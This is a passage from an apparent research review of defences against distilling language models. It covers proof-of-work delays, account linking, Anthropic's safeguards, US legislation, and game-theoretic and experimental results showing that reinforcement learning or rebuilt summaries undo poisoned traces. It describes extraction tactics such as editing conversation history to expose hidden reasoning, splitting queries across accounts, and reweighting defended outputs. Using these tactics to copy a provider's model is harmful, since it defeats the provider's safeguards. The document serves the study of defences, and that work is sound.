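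The provider makes the puzzles harder for users who seem to be extracting more information. To estimate how much each answer reveals, it trains 50 or 250 separate models and has them vote on each picture. More disagreement among the models means the answer reveals more. The provider adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with that expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The user's waiting time grows exponentially with the difference.

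Dziedzic and colleagues tested the puzzles on CIFAR-10. For 9,000 ordinary queries, the total time rose from 148 to 182 seconds. For an imitator that sent 9,000 photographs from a different collection, it rose from 148 to 23,921 seconds, a 161-fold increase but still less than seven hours. A second imitator had photographs of the right kind and a training method that also used unlabelled ones. Its time rose only from 132 to 163 seconds, and its copy reached 91.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.0 per cent for the first imitator's. The puzzles therefore delayed the less dangerous imitator far more. A company that copies a language model's coding ability is likely to be in the second imitator's position, because its questions resemble those of ordinary programmers.

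Users can also shorten exponential waiting times by splitting their queries across accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues used the function 1.0075ˣ, where x is the difference from an ordinary user. A difference of 1,000 on one account gives a wait of about 1,758 units of time. Spread evenly over ten accounts, the same difference gives a wait of about 2.1 units per account, or 21 in total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the wait for each query separately instead of by the user's running total, but they left this for future work.

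### When copying stops paying

These defences can all fail to prevent copying and still make it a bad investment. Suppose the provider sets its prices and limits first, and a rival then decides whether to copy the model, build its own or do neither. This is a Stackelberg game in which the rival's best response is whichever option earns the most. Copying stops paying when

$$\frac{n\,c}{u}+D+\pi\Lambda\;\ge\;V_{\text{copy}}-\max\big(V_{\text{own}}-S,\;0\big)$$

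Here n is the number of useful answers the rival needs, u is the share of purchased answers that are useful, and c is the full cost of each answer, including puzzles and replacement accounts. D is the cost of training the copy, and πΛ is the probability of a penalty times its size. V_copy is the value of a copied model, V_own is the value of a model the rival builds itself, and S is the cost of building that model. If the two models are equally valuable and the rival could profitably build its own, the condition is that copying costs at least S.

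LADS and honeypots reduce u, proof of work raises c, and sanctions raise πΛ. Withholding reasoning traces reduces V_copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

A defence probably has to raise the cost of copying a great deal. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, put the cost of distilling at 5 to 10 per cent of what American companies spend (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). He gave no basis for the figure, but it allows a rough calculation. Suppose building a model costs 100 and copying it costs 10, split evenly between buying answers and training. If the copy is as good as the original, the bill for answers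 has to rise from 5 to 95, or 19-fold, before copying stops being worthwhile. If the copy is worth 40 less, perhaps because it arrives a year late, an 11-fold rise to 55 is enough.

No provider could raise its list price that much, because honest customers would have to pay it too. Some of them buy as many answers as an imitator does. The provider therefore needs to identify imitators and raise c only for them.

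### Finding accounts that act together

Accounts that look ordinary individually can look suspicious as a group. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. But imitators can replace accounts and disguise their activity. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed unrelated requests into its traffic.

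Anthropic has since made its defences depend less on recognising each account. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. API accounts (those that let a customer's software query the model) created after August 31 cannot edit the history of a conversation with the newest models. Distillers had used such edits to extract hidden reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks other attempts, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The company also reports banning tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

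If distillers had to buy 10 to 100 times as much traffic to collect the same reasoning, that part of their bill would rise by about as much as the rough calculation requires. The figure is the strongest evidence for acting across many queries because it comes from real campaigns. But as Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear, it measures the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, not the ability of the models they trained. Distillers can still train on final answers and summaries. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it warns that distillers may move to providers with weaker defences.

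The defence also harms honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, so it could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests, and the customer pays for them. Anthropic says programmers may have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations or changes the available tools partway through. Heavy users are the most exposed because they send the most requests and run the most complicated software. Anthropic also loses revenue that it would have kept by doing nothing. According to 许, it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

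### Penalties set by governments

Governments can raise the expected penalty, πΛ, which no provider can do alone. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it called industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, The Next Web reported. Shared intelligence could help a provider recognise accounts that have already caused trouble elsewhere. However, the memorandum set no penalties, and by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to its export-restricting Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese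 Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would go further. It would require federal agencies to identify foreign entities that illicitly access American models to copy them, and would subject those entities to export controls and sanctions (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22 by 43 votes to 0. It had not become law by November 15, when Hansen urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not act before the congressional term ends in early January 2027. A separate House bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. That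 guidance would at best lower imitators' success rate, and the bill would add no penalty.

Sanctions would deter a rival only if it expected to be caught and had something to lose. The Congressional Budget Office expects H.R. 8283 to affect "very few additional people and entities". That could be enough, since American agencies have publicly accused only six companies. But a developer that already has limited access to American technology may care less about losing a little more of that access than about getting a model at a tenth of the price.

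The bill could also apply to people who are not imitators. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports action against large-scale copying but warns that the current text could discourage legitimate research. Critics cited by 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮*, object that the bill relies on breaches of a provider's terms of service, private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the bill limited to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and want the government to be required to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names.

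## The case that useful answers will always teach an imitator

The defences in the previous section mostly leave each answer alone. Some researchers think that changing the answers could never work, because whatever makes an answer useful to a reader also makes it useful for training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, set out an argument with three premises:

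1. An answer that helps a reader contains the reasoning behind it, or enough of the reasoning for someone to fill in the rest.
2. An imitator can use an ordinary language model to fill in the rest. The result need not match the provider's hidden reasoning, as long as a student can learn from it.
3. Further training then corrects the errors and bad habits that the student picked up from the rebuilt reasoning.

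Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence applied to single answers is unlikely to prevent imitation unless it removes information that readers want. For example, leaving steps out of a proof makes more work for an imitator, but also for a mathematician who asked for the same proof. They expect customers to prefer a better model with weaker defences, so they doubt that any provider would leave out such information.

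Work on image classifiers gives the argument some support. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tested a defence meant to stop outsiders from inferring private facts from a classifier's answers. Adjusting one setting made the classifier both more accurate and more private against such attacks. But that setting could reduce the accuracy of a distilled copy only by reducing the original's as well.

### Adding reinforcement learning

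The premise about further training is the new part of the argument. According to Javaheri and colleagues, all earlier tests, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measured the student straight after distillation. A company that wants the best possible model would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. The student then attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

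Javaheri and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same mathematics problems. The teacher for most students was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500. The last two draw on the same collection of competition problems, so they are not independent tests.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
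|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for all five smaller students. It also did so for two of the three larger students, which the researchers lacked the computing power to train with one method and then the other. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which tended to write computer code and make up the output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit, and distillation removed it.

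Distillation followed by further training gave the best result every time, so an imitator has good reason to continue training after distillation. Distilling first added more than six points for the Llama and Gemma students but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen students.

### Why occasional success is enough

A student that has just finished distillation may get most problems wrong and still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose it solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

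$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, an ordinary accuracy test will nearly always record a failure. But over 128 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 72 per cent, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever worked. More training doesn't help if p is zero, because there are no successes to strengthen.

Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Distillation gave students a small chance on problems they previously could not solve. On this view, an imitator needs the provider's answers mainly to make success possible, and can then make success reliable on its own. A defence that makes the student less reliable may therefore not hold the imitator back for long.

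The mathematics suggests why the two methods differ. Distillation reduces the KL divergence D(P_T ‖ P_S), where P_T is the teacher's distribution over answers and P_S is the student's. This divergence is infinite if the student never gives an answer that the teacher sometimes gives, so the student has to spread its probability over all the teacher's methods. Some of that probability may land on wrong answers in between. In reinforcement learning, r(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a common version of the method maximises

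$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P_S}[r(x)]+\beta H(P_S)$$

H is the entropy, which rewards variety, and β sets how much variety counts. Maximising this objective is the same as minimising D(P_S ‖ P*), where P*(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)/β). P* can be thought of as an imaginary teacher that favours all correct answers equally. Because the student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, the student loses little by using only one correct method, especially when β is small. This makes it more accurate on a single attempt but may leave it with fewer ways to solve an unfamiliar problem.

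### Poisoned traces after more training

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a defence would survive. They applied ADS, which picks tokens that are bad for a student to train on, at three strengths. These cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original level. The main experiment used a small Qwen student, and a second used a Llama student and the two lower strengths. The table shows average accuracy on the same three tests, in per cent.

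| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | Qwen 0.5B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, low strength | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, mild | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, high | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, low and mild ADS looked effective after distillation, but reinforcement learning then removed the whole difference. Javaheri and colleagues present this as a broken defence. However, even undefended traces left this student only 0.3 points above the level it reached with no distillation, so the defence had almost no benefit to withhold, and the result doesn't show that it failed.

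The Llama student is a better test because undefended traces did raise its score, by 3.6 points. With low or mild ADS applied to the traces, it scored two to three points lower than it would have without distillation, even after reinforcement learning. Much of that shortfall came from GSM8K, but ADS also removed essentially all the benefit of distillation on the two harder tests.

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama student may simply have had a worse teacher. The imitator ends up with a worse model either way, but a worse teacher also harms customers, who use it too. In the Llama test, ADS had no noticeable effect on the student until the teacher had lost at least 10 per cent of its accuracy, which Javaheri and colleagues think is too much for a provider to accept. Newer defences may reduce the teacher's accuracy less. Dao and colleagues argue that spoiled text does not fully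 explain the harm their adapter does to students when the teacher stays accurate. To answer Javaheri and colleagues, someone would need to show that this harm persists after reinforcement learning.

The high setting also did lasting harm to the Qwen student, which finished about six points below its expected score without any distillation. Libon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the imitator more queries instead of more training. Extra queries helped against mild ADS but made almost no difference against strong ADS, because asking again rarely produced a usable trace. In both cases, the stronger protection also degraded the teacher so much that few people would pay for it.

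### Learning from summaries

Several providers hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. If the argument is right, an imitator should be able to rebuild the reasoning from a summary that lets a reader follow it. To test this, Javaheri and colleagues had a weak language model expand summaries and final answers into full solutions, then trained a student model on those solutions.

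They began with an open teacher, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that they could compare rebuilt reasoning with the original. A smaller Qwen model wrote the summaries, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had never been trained to reason through reinforcement learning expanded them. The student was the basic version of the same Llama model. Its accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

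| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Immediately after distillation, training on the rebuilt traces looked clearly worse than training on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, it worked as well on the two harder tests, and both did much better than reinforcement learning alone. The student needed the information in the summaries in the form of worked solutions. There was no lasting gain from training on solutions the expanding model wrote without seeing the summaries, or from training directly on the summaries.

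On GSM8K, by contrast, the student trained on rebuilt traces finished 12 points behind the one trained on full traces, and 4 points behind the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably concentrate on the harder tests, because an imitator mostly wants abilities it does not already have. Over all three tests, though, the rebuilt traces gave only about two fifths of the benefit of the full ones. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder problems, closed the gap on GSM8K but opened a gap of about two points on the other tests.

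The researchers then repeated the test with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the companies show to customers. They obtained full traces from the first two for comparison. After reinforcement learning, students trained on rebuilt traces performed about as well as students trained on full ones. The students trained on full traces averaged 29.1 per cent with Claude's and 28.8 per cent with GPT-5 mini's.

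These figures are slightly below the 30.5 per cent that the same student reached with full traces from the much weaker Qwen teacher. The student's size probably limited its score, so the test is weak evidence about whether summaries can pass on the abilities that make a leading model valuable. The problems were also easy for the commercial models. One asks in how many orders a boy can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. Claude's summary includes the formula, the numbers to put into it and the answer, 210, so there was hardly any reasoning left to rebuild. A summary of a day's work on a large program would leave out far more.

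The finding about summaries also rests on Qwen alone. Qwen students ended up equally good whether they had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or none, and two other small models performed too poorly to be informative. Javaheri and colleagues trained no model above 3 billion parameters with both methods, and tested only mathematics. They argue that larger laboratories already combine distillation with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did in its published method. This supports their account of what imitators do, but it is not evidence that a defence would fail against a large student.

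### Nine defences without reinforcement learning

If reworded answers teach as well as the originals, some defences should fail even against a passive imitator. Bo Jiang tested this in *DistillGuard*, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student trained once on 10,000 answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. Jiang tried nine defence settings in three categories:

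- "Perturbation" had another model paraphrase the answers, at three strengths.
- "Poisoning" replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones.
- "Throttling" removed the reasoning, or cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

For each test b, Jiang measured distillation effectiveness as a ratio of scores:

$$\mathrm{DE}_b=\frac{S_b(\text{student trained on defended answers})}{S_b(\text{student trained on undefended answers})}$$

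Each value is the average for its category. A value of 1 means the defence made no difference, and lower values mean more protection. HumanEval+ tests programming, and in MT-Bench another language model marks answers to conversational questions.

| Test | Perturbation | Poisoning | Throttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.802 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.006 |
| MT-Bench | 1.005 | 0.944 | 0.974 |
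| Average of the three | 0.993 | 0.974 | 0.927 |

Removing the reasoning was the only setting that made a large difference on any test. It cut the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, although the student's programming score rose slightly. Jiang suggests that code is harder to protect because a working program already shows how it solves the problem.

The ratio may make defences look weaker than they are, because it doesn't account for what the student could do before training. If a student scored 65 before training and 68 after training on undefended answers, a defence that removed the whole benefit would bring the score back to 65, but Jiang's measure would still be 0.96. The Qwen student was already capable, so some of the ratios near 1 could hide a real loss. Measuring the share of the gain from training that each defence removed would have avoided this problem.

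The result for removed reasoning is also hard to interpret. Jiang reports that the teacher's own accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent under this defence. If the program had deleted only the working, the teacher's accuracy should not have changed. Perhaps it also deleted many of the final answers or left them in a form that the test could not read. In that case, the student did badly partly because its training data contained few usable answers.

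Jiang infers from the failure of paraphrasing that a change that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning also preserves its value for training. He calls this an observation, "not a formal impossibility proof". His paraphraser was not designed to harm a student, and he did not test ADS or similar methods. There is also some evidence against the rule. A student learned less from traces that Ding and colleagues had rewritten than from the originals, although most readers found the rewritten traces about as informative. Nobody has reported whether that difference would survive reinforcement learning.

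### What the theorems prove

A proof that useful answers always teach an imitator would have to cover every defence. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, come close to this for a much simpler kind of model, one that returns a single number. When a customer sends a question x, the provider returns f(x) plus an error of its choosing. Let U be the average squared error in the answers that customers receive, and let f̂ be the imitator's copy after n questions. Then, whatever defence the provider uses, an imitator can build a copy with

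$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat f-f\|^2\;\le\;C\,U\qquad\text{as long as } U \text{ is at least of order } n^{-2\alpha/d}$$

where C is a constant, d is the number of inputs in each question, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the answers vary with the question. The imitator can do this with one of the simplest methods in statistics, called nearest neighbours. To answer a new question, it finds the most similar questions it has already asked and averages the provider's answers to them. If customers get good answers, so does the imitator, because it is handing out the same answers.

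This theorem assumes that the imitator's questions come from the same distribution as the customers', and that similar questions have similar answers. It also becomes useless as questions grow more complicated. With 100 inputs and α = 1, halving the smallest U it covers takes 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many questions. A prompt to a language model is far more complicated than that, so the theorem does not establish whether useful text answers will always teach an imitator.

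Wang, Yang and Ding conclude, more hopefully, that the pattern of the errors matters. Independent errors cancel out when the imitator averages many answers. For simple yes-or-no classifiers, they prove that flipping answers at random gives essentially no protection, as long as fewer than half are flipped. An error that always points the same way does not cancel, so the imitator learns it. But it affects customers just as much, and the copy ends up about as good as the service.

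To make the copy worse than the service, the provider has to exploit the imitator's method. Wang, Yang and Ding show how to do this when the imitator fits a polynomial curve to the answers. The provider adds errors that resemble a more complicated curve, and the imitator fits that curve instead of the true one. In some cases, the copy's error can exceed the error in the customers' answers by a factor that grows without limit. Useful answers therefore don't always teach an imitator that is committed to polynomials. An imitator that suspected the trick could probably switch to a nearest-neighbour method and recover most of the lost accuracy.

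Other researchers have proved lower limits on an imitator's error, which count against the pessimistic argument. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, considers a provider that randomly changes its outputs. For certain kinds of change, no imitator can push its error below a fixed level with only polynomially many queries. *Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives a similar lower limit for a provider that obscures its word-by-word probabilities. This limit grows at least as fast as the square of how strongly the provider obscures them.

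These limits apply to how closely a student can match the teacher, which an imitator may not care about. Two models can give different probabilities to almost every word and still solve the same problems. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble the teacher's. A student can therefore keep improving as a competitor even if its error in matching the teacher stays above the floor.

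Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, measure how much a teacher's scores for possible next tokens reveal beyond the correct token itself. Let X be the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's scores. The measure is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(X;Z\mid Y)=H(X\mid Y)-H(X\mid Z,Y)$$

where H(X | Y) is the remaining uncertainty about X once Y is known. Fang and colleagues multiply the scores by a matrix, which they train to keep the correct token likely while misdirecting a proxy student. They prove that this cannot increase the measure. But it need not reduce it either, because an imitator could reverse any matrix that has an inverse, and a matrix like theirs, which adds a small correction to the original scores, usually does.

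The best this defence could do is bring the measure to zero. As Fang and colleagues point out, the student would then learn from the correct tokens alone, which is ordinary training on text. Their results on MATH-500 show how much that leaves. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.8 per cent with the teacher's original scores, 44.0 per cent with the altered ones and 49.4 per cent with only the correct text. An imitator that noticed the defence could ignore the scores and lose 1.4 points. (The correct text came from the dataset, so a real imitator would also need a source of good answers, such as the provider's.)

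*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) considers defences that monitor the questions put to a model without changing its answers. It proves that, for models as complex as a moderately large decision tree, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest customers use the model freely (completeness) and catch imitators before they can copy it (soundness). The proof relies on a widely used assumption in cryptography, that it is very hard to recover a secret string of bits from clues when some of the clues are wrong.

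The proof builds on a technique that Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, proposed for laboratories that want to outsource experiments without revealing what they are looking for. The imitator disguises its questions so that no efficient program can tell them from an honest customer's. Because the imitator knows the disguise, it can still use the answers. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that imitators can be detected from their questions alone. It does not cover detection that also uses payment details or the timing of requests, which Anthropic has used to link accounts. Nobody has yet shown how to disguise a million programming questions in this way.

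No theorem shows that useful answers from a language model will always teach an imitator. The closest result is a proof about smooth functions with few inputs, and other proofs show the opposite for particular defences and imitators. For language models, the evidence for the claim comes from experiments, most of which used small student models and mathematics problems.

### Refusals, cost and delay

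Even if useful answers always teach an imitator, a provider can refuse to give some of them. Javaheri and colleagues accept that refusing a whole subject can work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own abilities in that field. Security researchers lose the same answers, but most customers do not need them. A provider could hardly refuse questions about mathematics or programming, which are among the main things customers pay for and imitators want.

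Repairing a student through reinforcement learning also requires tasks that a program can mark. Mathematics and code with tests meet this requirement and are valuable targets, but there is no simple check for a good legal argument or a sound business plan. An imitator might have another model judge such answers, but it is unknown whether this would undo a defence, because Javaheri and colleagues tested only problems with definite answers.

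Reinforcement learning is also expensive. Javaheri and colleagues describe it as the part of a language model's later training that needs the most computing power, while rebuilding traces from summaries needs far less. A well-funded laboratory would do the reinforcement learning anyway, so the defence would add almost nothing to its costs. A smaller imitator that had hoped to rely on distillation alone might be unable to afford reinforcement learning.

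A provider may also be content to slow imitators down. Dziedzic and colleagues left all predictions intact and only made them harder to collect, so the argument about useful answers does not apply to their defence. If a rival needs an extra six months to repair its student model, the provider can sell a better model in the meantime. None of these experiments measured how long the repair takes or what it costs for a commercial-size model.

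## What each side does when it answers the other

Much of the disagreement about defences stems from different assumptions about what an imitator does with the provider's answers. Li and colleagues assume it trains its student to match the teacher as closely as possible. Ngo and Chattopadhyay expect it to discover the damage only after it has paid for the answers and trained on them. They therefore advise providers to keep sending altered answers to a suspect account, because a ban would warn the imitator. Javaheri and colleagues expect it to continue with reinforcement learning. Hartman and colleagues give it a list of training procedures and assume it finds the best one.

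Libon and colleagues describe an imitator by its number of queries, its number of different prompts and what the provider's interface allows. An imitator with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 queries can send each prompt four times, or resend only the prompts that got wrong answers. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test of a defence should give the imitator at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs. If a defence leaves the teacher right 80 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs 1.25 queries on average to get a correct answer, so the imitator should get at least 1.25 queries per prompt.

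In the distillation game of Allouah and colleagues, the imitator's response is much simpler. It only decides how much weight each answer should have in training, without sending further queries or rewriting anything. This is simple enough to work out exactly. Any more capable imitator could do the same, so Allouah and colleagues treat what this one learns as a lower limit on what a defence lets an imitator learn.

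### Three distributions and two budgets

Let x be a prompt, drawn from a distribution 𝒟, and let y be a complete output, including its reasoning and final answer. The reference teacher, π_ref(y | x), is the undefended model. The released teacher, π_rel(y | x), is the model customers and imitators get. The effective distribution, π_eff(y | x), is the mix of outputs the student trains on after the imitator has reweighted them. It describes the training data, not the trained student.

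The provider may move the released teacher only a limited distance from the reference teacher, and the imitator may move its training data only a limited distance from the release:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{rel}})\big]\le\rho$$

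Here ε is the fidelity budget and ρ is the adaptation budget, both measured in nats and averaged over prompts. With a fidelity budget of 0.05, for example, a provider could change its answers to one prompt in ten by 0.5 nats and leave the other nine unchanged.

The game also needs a value function, v(x, y), which scores how much training on an output would help the imitator. The full objective is

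$$\mathcal V(\varepsilon,\rho)=\inf_{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}}\;\sup_{\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

where each player stays within its budget. The expectation is the average value of the imitator's training data. The imitator sees the release and makes this average as high as it can (the supremum). The provider moves first and picks the release for which the imitator's best result is lowest (the infimum). The game is therefore a Stackelberg game, and 𝒱 is its minimax value.

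This objective scores each output separately, so a hundred copies of a good trace count for as much as a hundred different traces of the same value. Diao and colleagues' defence, which works by giving many accounts the same answers, would therefore look useless in this game. The adaptation budget partly makes up for this by stopping the imitator from putting all its weight on a few outputs.

### How the imitator reweights

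Suppose the provider has already published π_rel. The imitator wants the highest average value it can get with ρ nats. The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, which turns a limit into a price. Let 1/η be the price of one nat, and let μ(x) be a second multiplier that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The imitator then maximises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{eff}}\,v-\frac1\eta\Big(\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{eff}}\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}}-\rho\Big)-\mu(x)\Big(\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{eff}}-1\Big)\Big]$$

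At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any output makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v(x,y)-\frac1\eta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)}+1\Big)-\mu(x)=0$$

and solving for the effective distribution gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\star}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y')}}$$

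This is an exponential tilt towards valuable outputs. The KL divergence curves upwards as the imitator moves away from the release, so this point is the maximum. A larger η makes the imitator more selective and uses more nats of the budget. When the budget binds, η is the one value at which the average divergence equals ρ.

In the first example of KL divergence, a provider cut the share of full worked solutions from 90 to 50 per cent and gave bare results the rest of the time, a change of 0.51 nats. Suppose a full solution has a value of one and a bare result a value of zero. With η = 1, the imitator raises the share of full solutions in its training data from 50 to 73 per cent, a change of 0.11 nats. With η = ln 9, or about 2.2, it restores the share to 90 per cent, a change of 0.37 nats. The imitator can therefore reverse the defence with a smaller budget than the provider needed to put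 it in place.

If ρ is zero, η is also zero and the imitator is passive. In this example, a budget of 0.69 nats (ln 2) is enough for the imitator to train on full solutions alone. A larger budget does not bind, because no other weighting is better. In general, an imitator whose budget does not bind puts all its weight on the most valuable outputs released for each prompt, dividing it in any way among ties. Reweighting gains nothing if all the outputs for a prompt are equally valuable.

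### How the provider responds

The provider's problem is the same with the sign reversed, since it wants the average value to be low. The same steps give

$$\pi_{\mathrm{rel}}^{\star}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

where λ plays the part of η, and the symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled to add up to one. In the example, λ = ln 9 is what turns 90 per cent full solutions into 50.

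With a fidelity budget of zero, λ is zero and the provider releases the reference teacher unchanged. With 2.30 nats (ln 10), it can give bare results every time, and a larger budget adds nothing. With real text, a provider with no limit on fidelity would send whichever string teaches the least, even gibberish, because a language model gives a tiny probability to almost any string.

Allouah and colleagues call this rule the provider's best response to a "fixed student", which in their derivation trains on the released outputs without reweighting them. A provider that expects the imitator to reweight has to solve the full game, where the equilibrium release is generally different. Allouah and colleagues derive both of their defences from the simpler rule.

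### Scoring an output by its effect on training

Neither formula is of use until someone supplies the value function. One natural choice is the inner product of gradients that ADS uses to judge tokens, with the sign reversed and applied to a whole output. With θ₀ for the student's starting weights and ℒ for its loss on the task the imitator cares about, it is

$$v_{\mathrm{grad}}(x,y)=-\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_0),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{stu}}(y\mid x;\theta_0)\big\rangle$$

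The score is positive when a small training step on y would lower the task loss.

Allouah and colleagues use this score to turn the imitator's response into a test that anyone can run on a defence. The adaptive student trains on the released traces in small batches, and for each batch the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the student's current loss on held-out examples of the task.
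2. It scores each trace in the batch by the formula above, using the student's current weights.
3. It gives each trace a weight proportional to exp(ηv), scaled so that the weights in the batch add up to one.
4. It updates the student on the weighted batch.

If three traces score 2, 0 and −2 and η is 0.5, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A passive student would give each a third. The program recalculates the scores as the student learns, so a trace can have a large weight early in training and a small one later. In one low-scoring trace about a spaceship that slows down as passengers board, the teacher begins sensibly and then writes "raiding" over and over. The imitator can give this trace a low weight without knowing which defence produced it, or even that a defence was used.

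The imitator does need examples of the task that it trusts. For GSM8K, Allouah and colleagues held out 2,246 problems in addition to the 5,238 used for training. Such examples are easy to find in public collections for mathematics, but an imitator copying a rarer skill may have to write its own.

The program also differs slightly from the theorem. In the theorem, the imitator shifts weight between answers to the same prompt, and the mix of prompts stays fixed. But the experiments used one trace per prompt, so each trace would get all of its prompt's weight whatever its score. The program instead compares traces for different problems and trains more on some problems than on others. A sensible imitator would do this, but the formal game does not include it.

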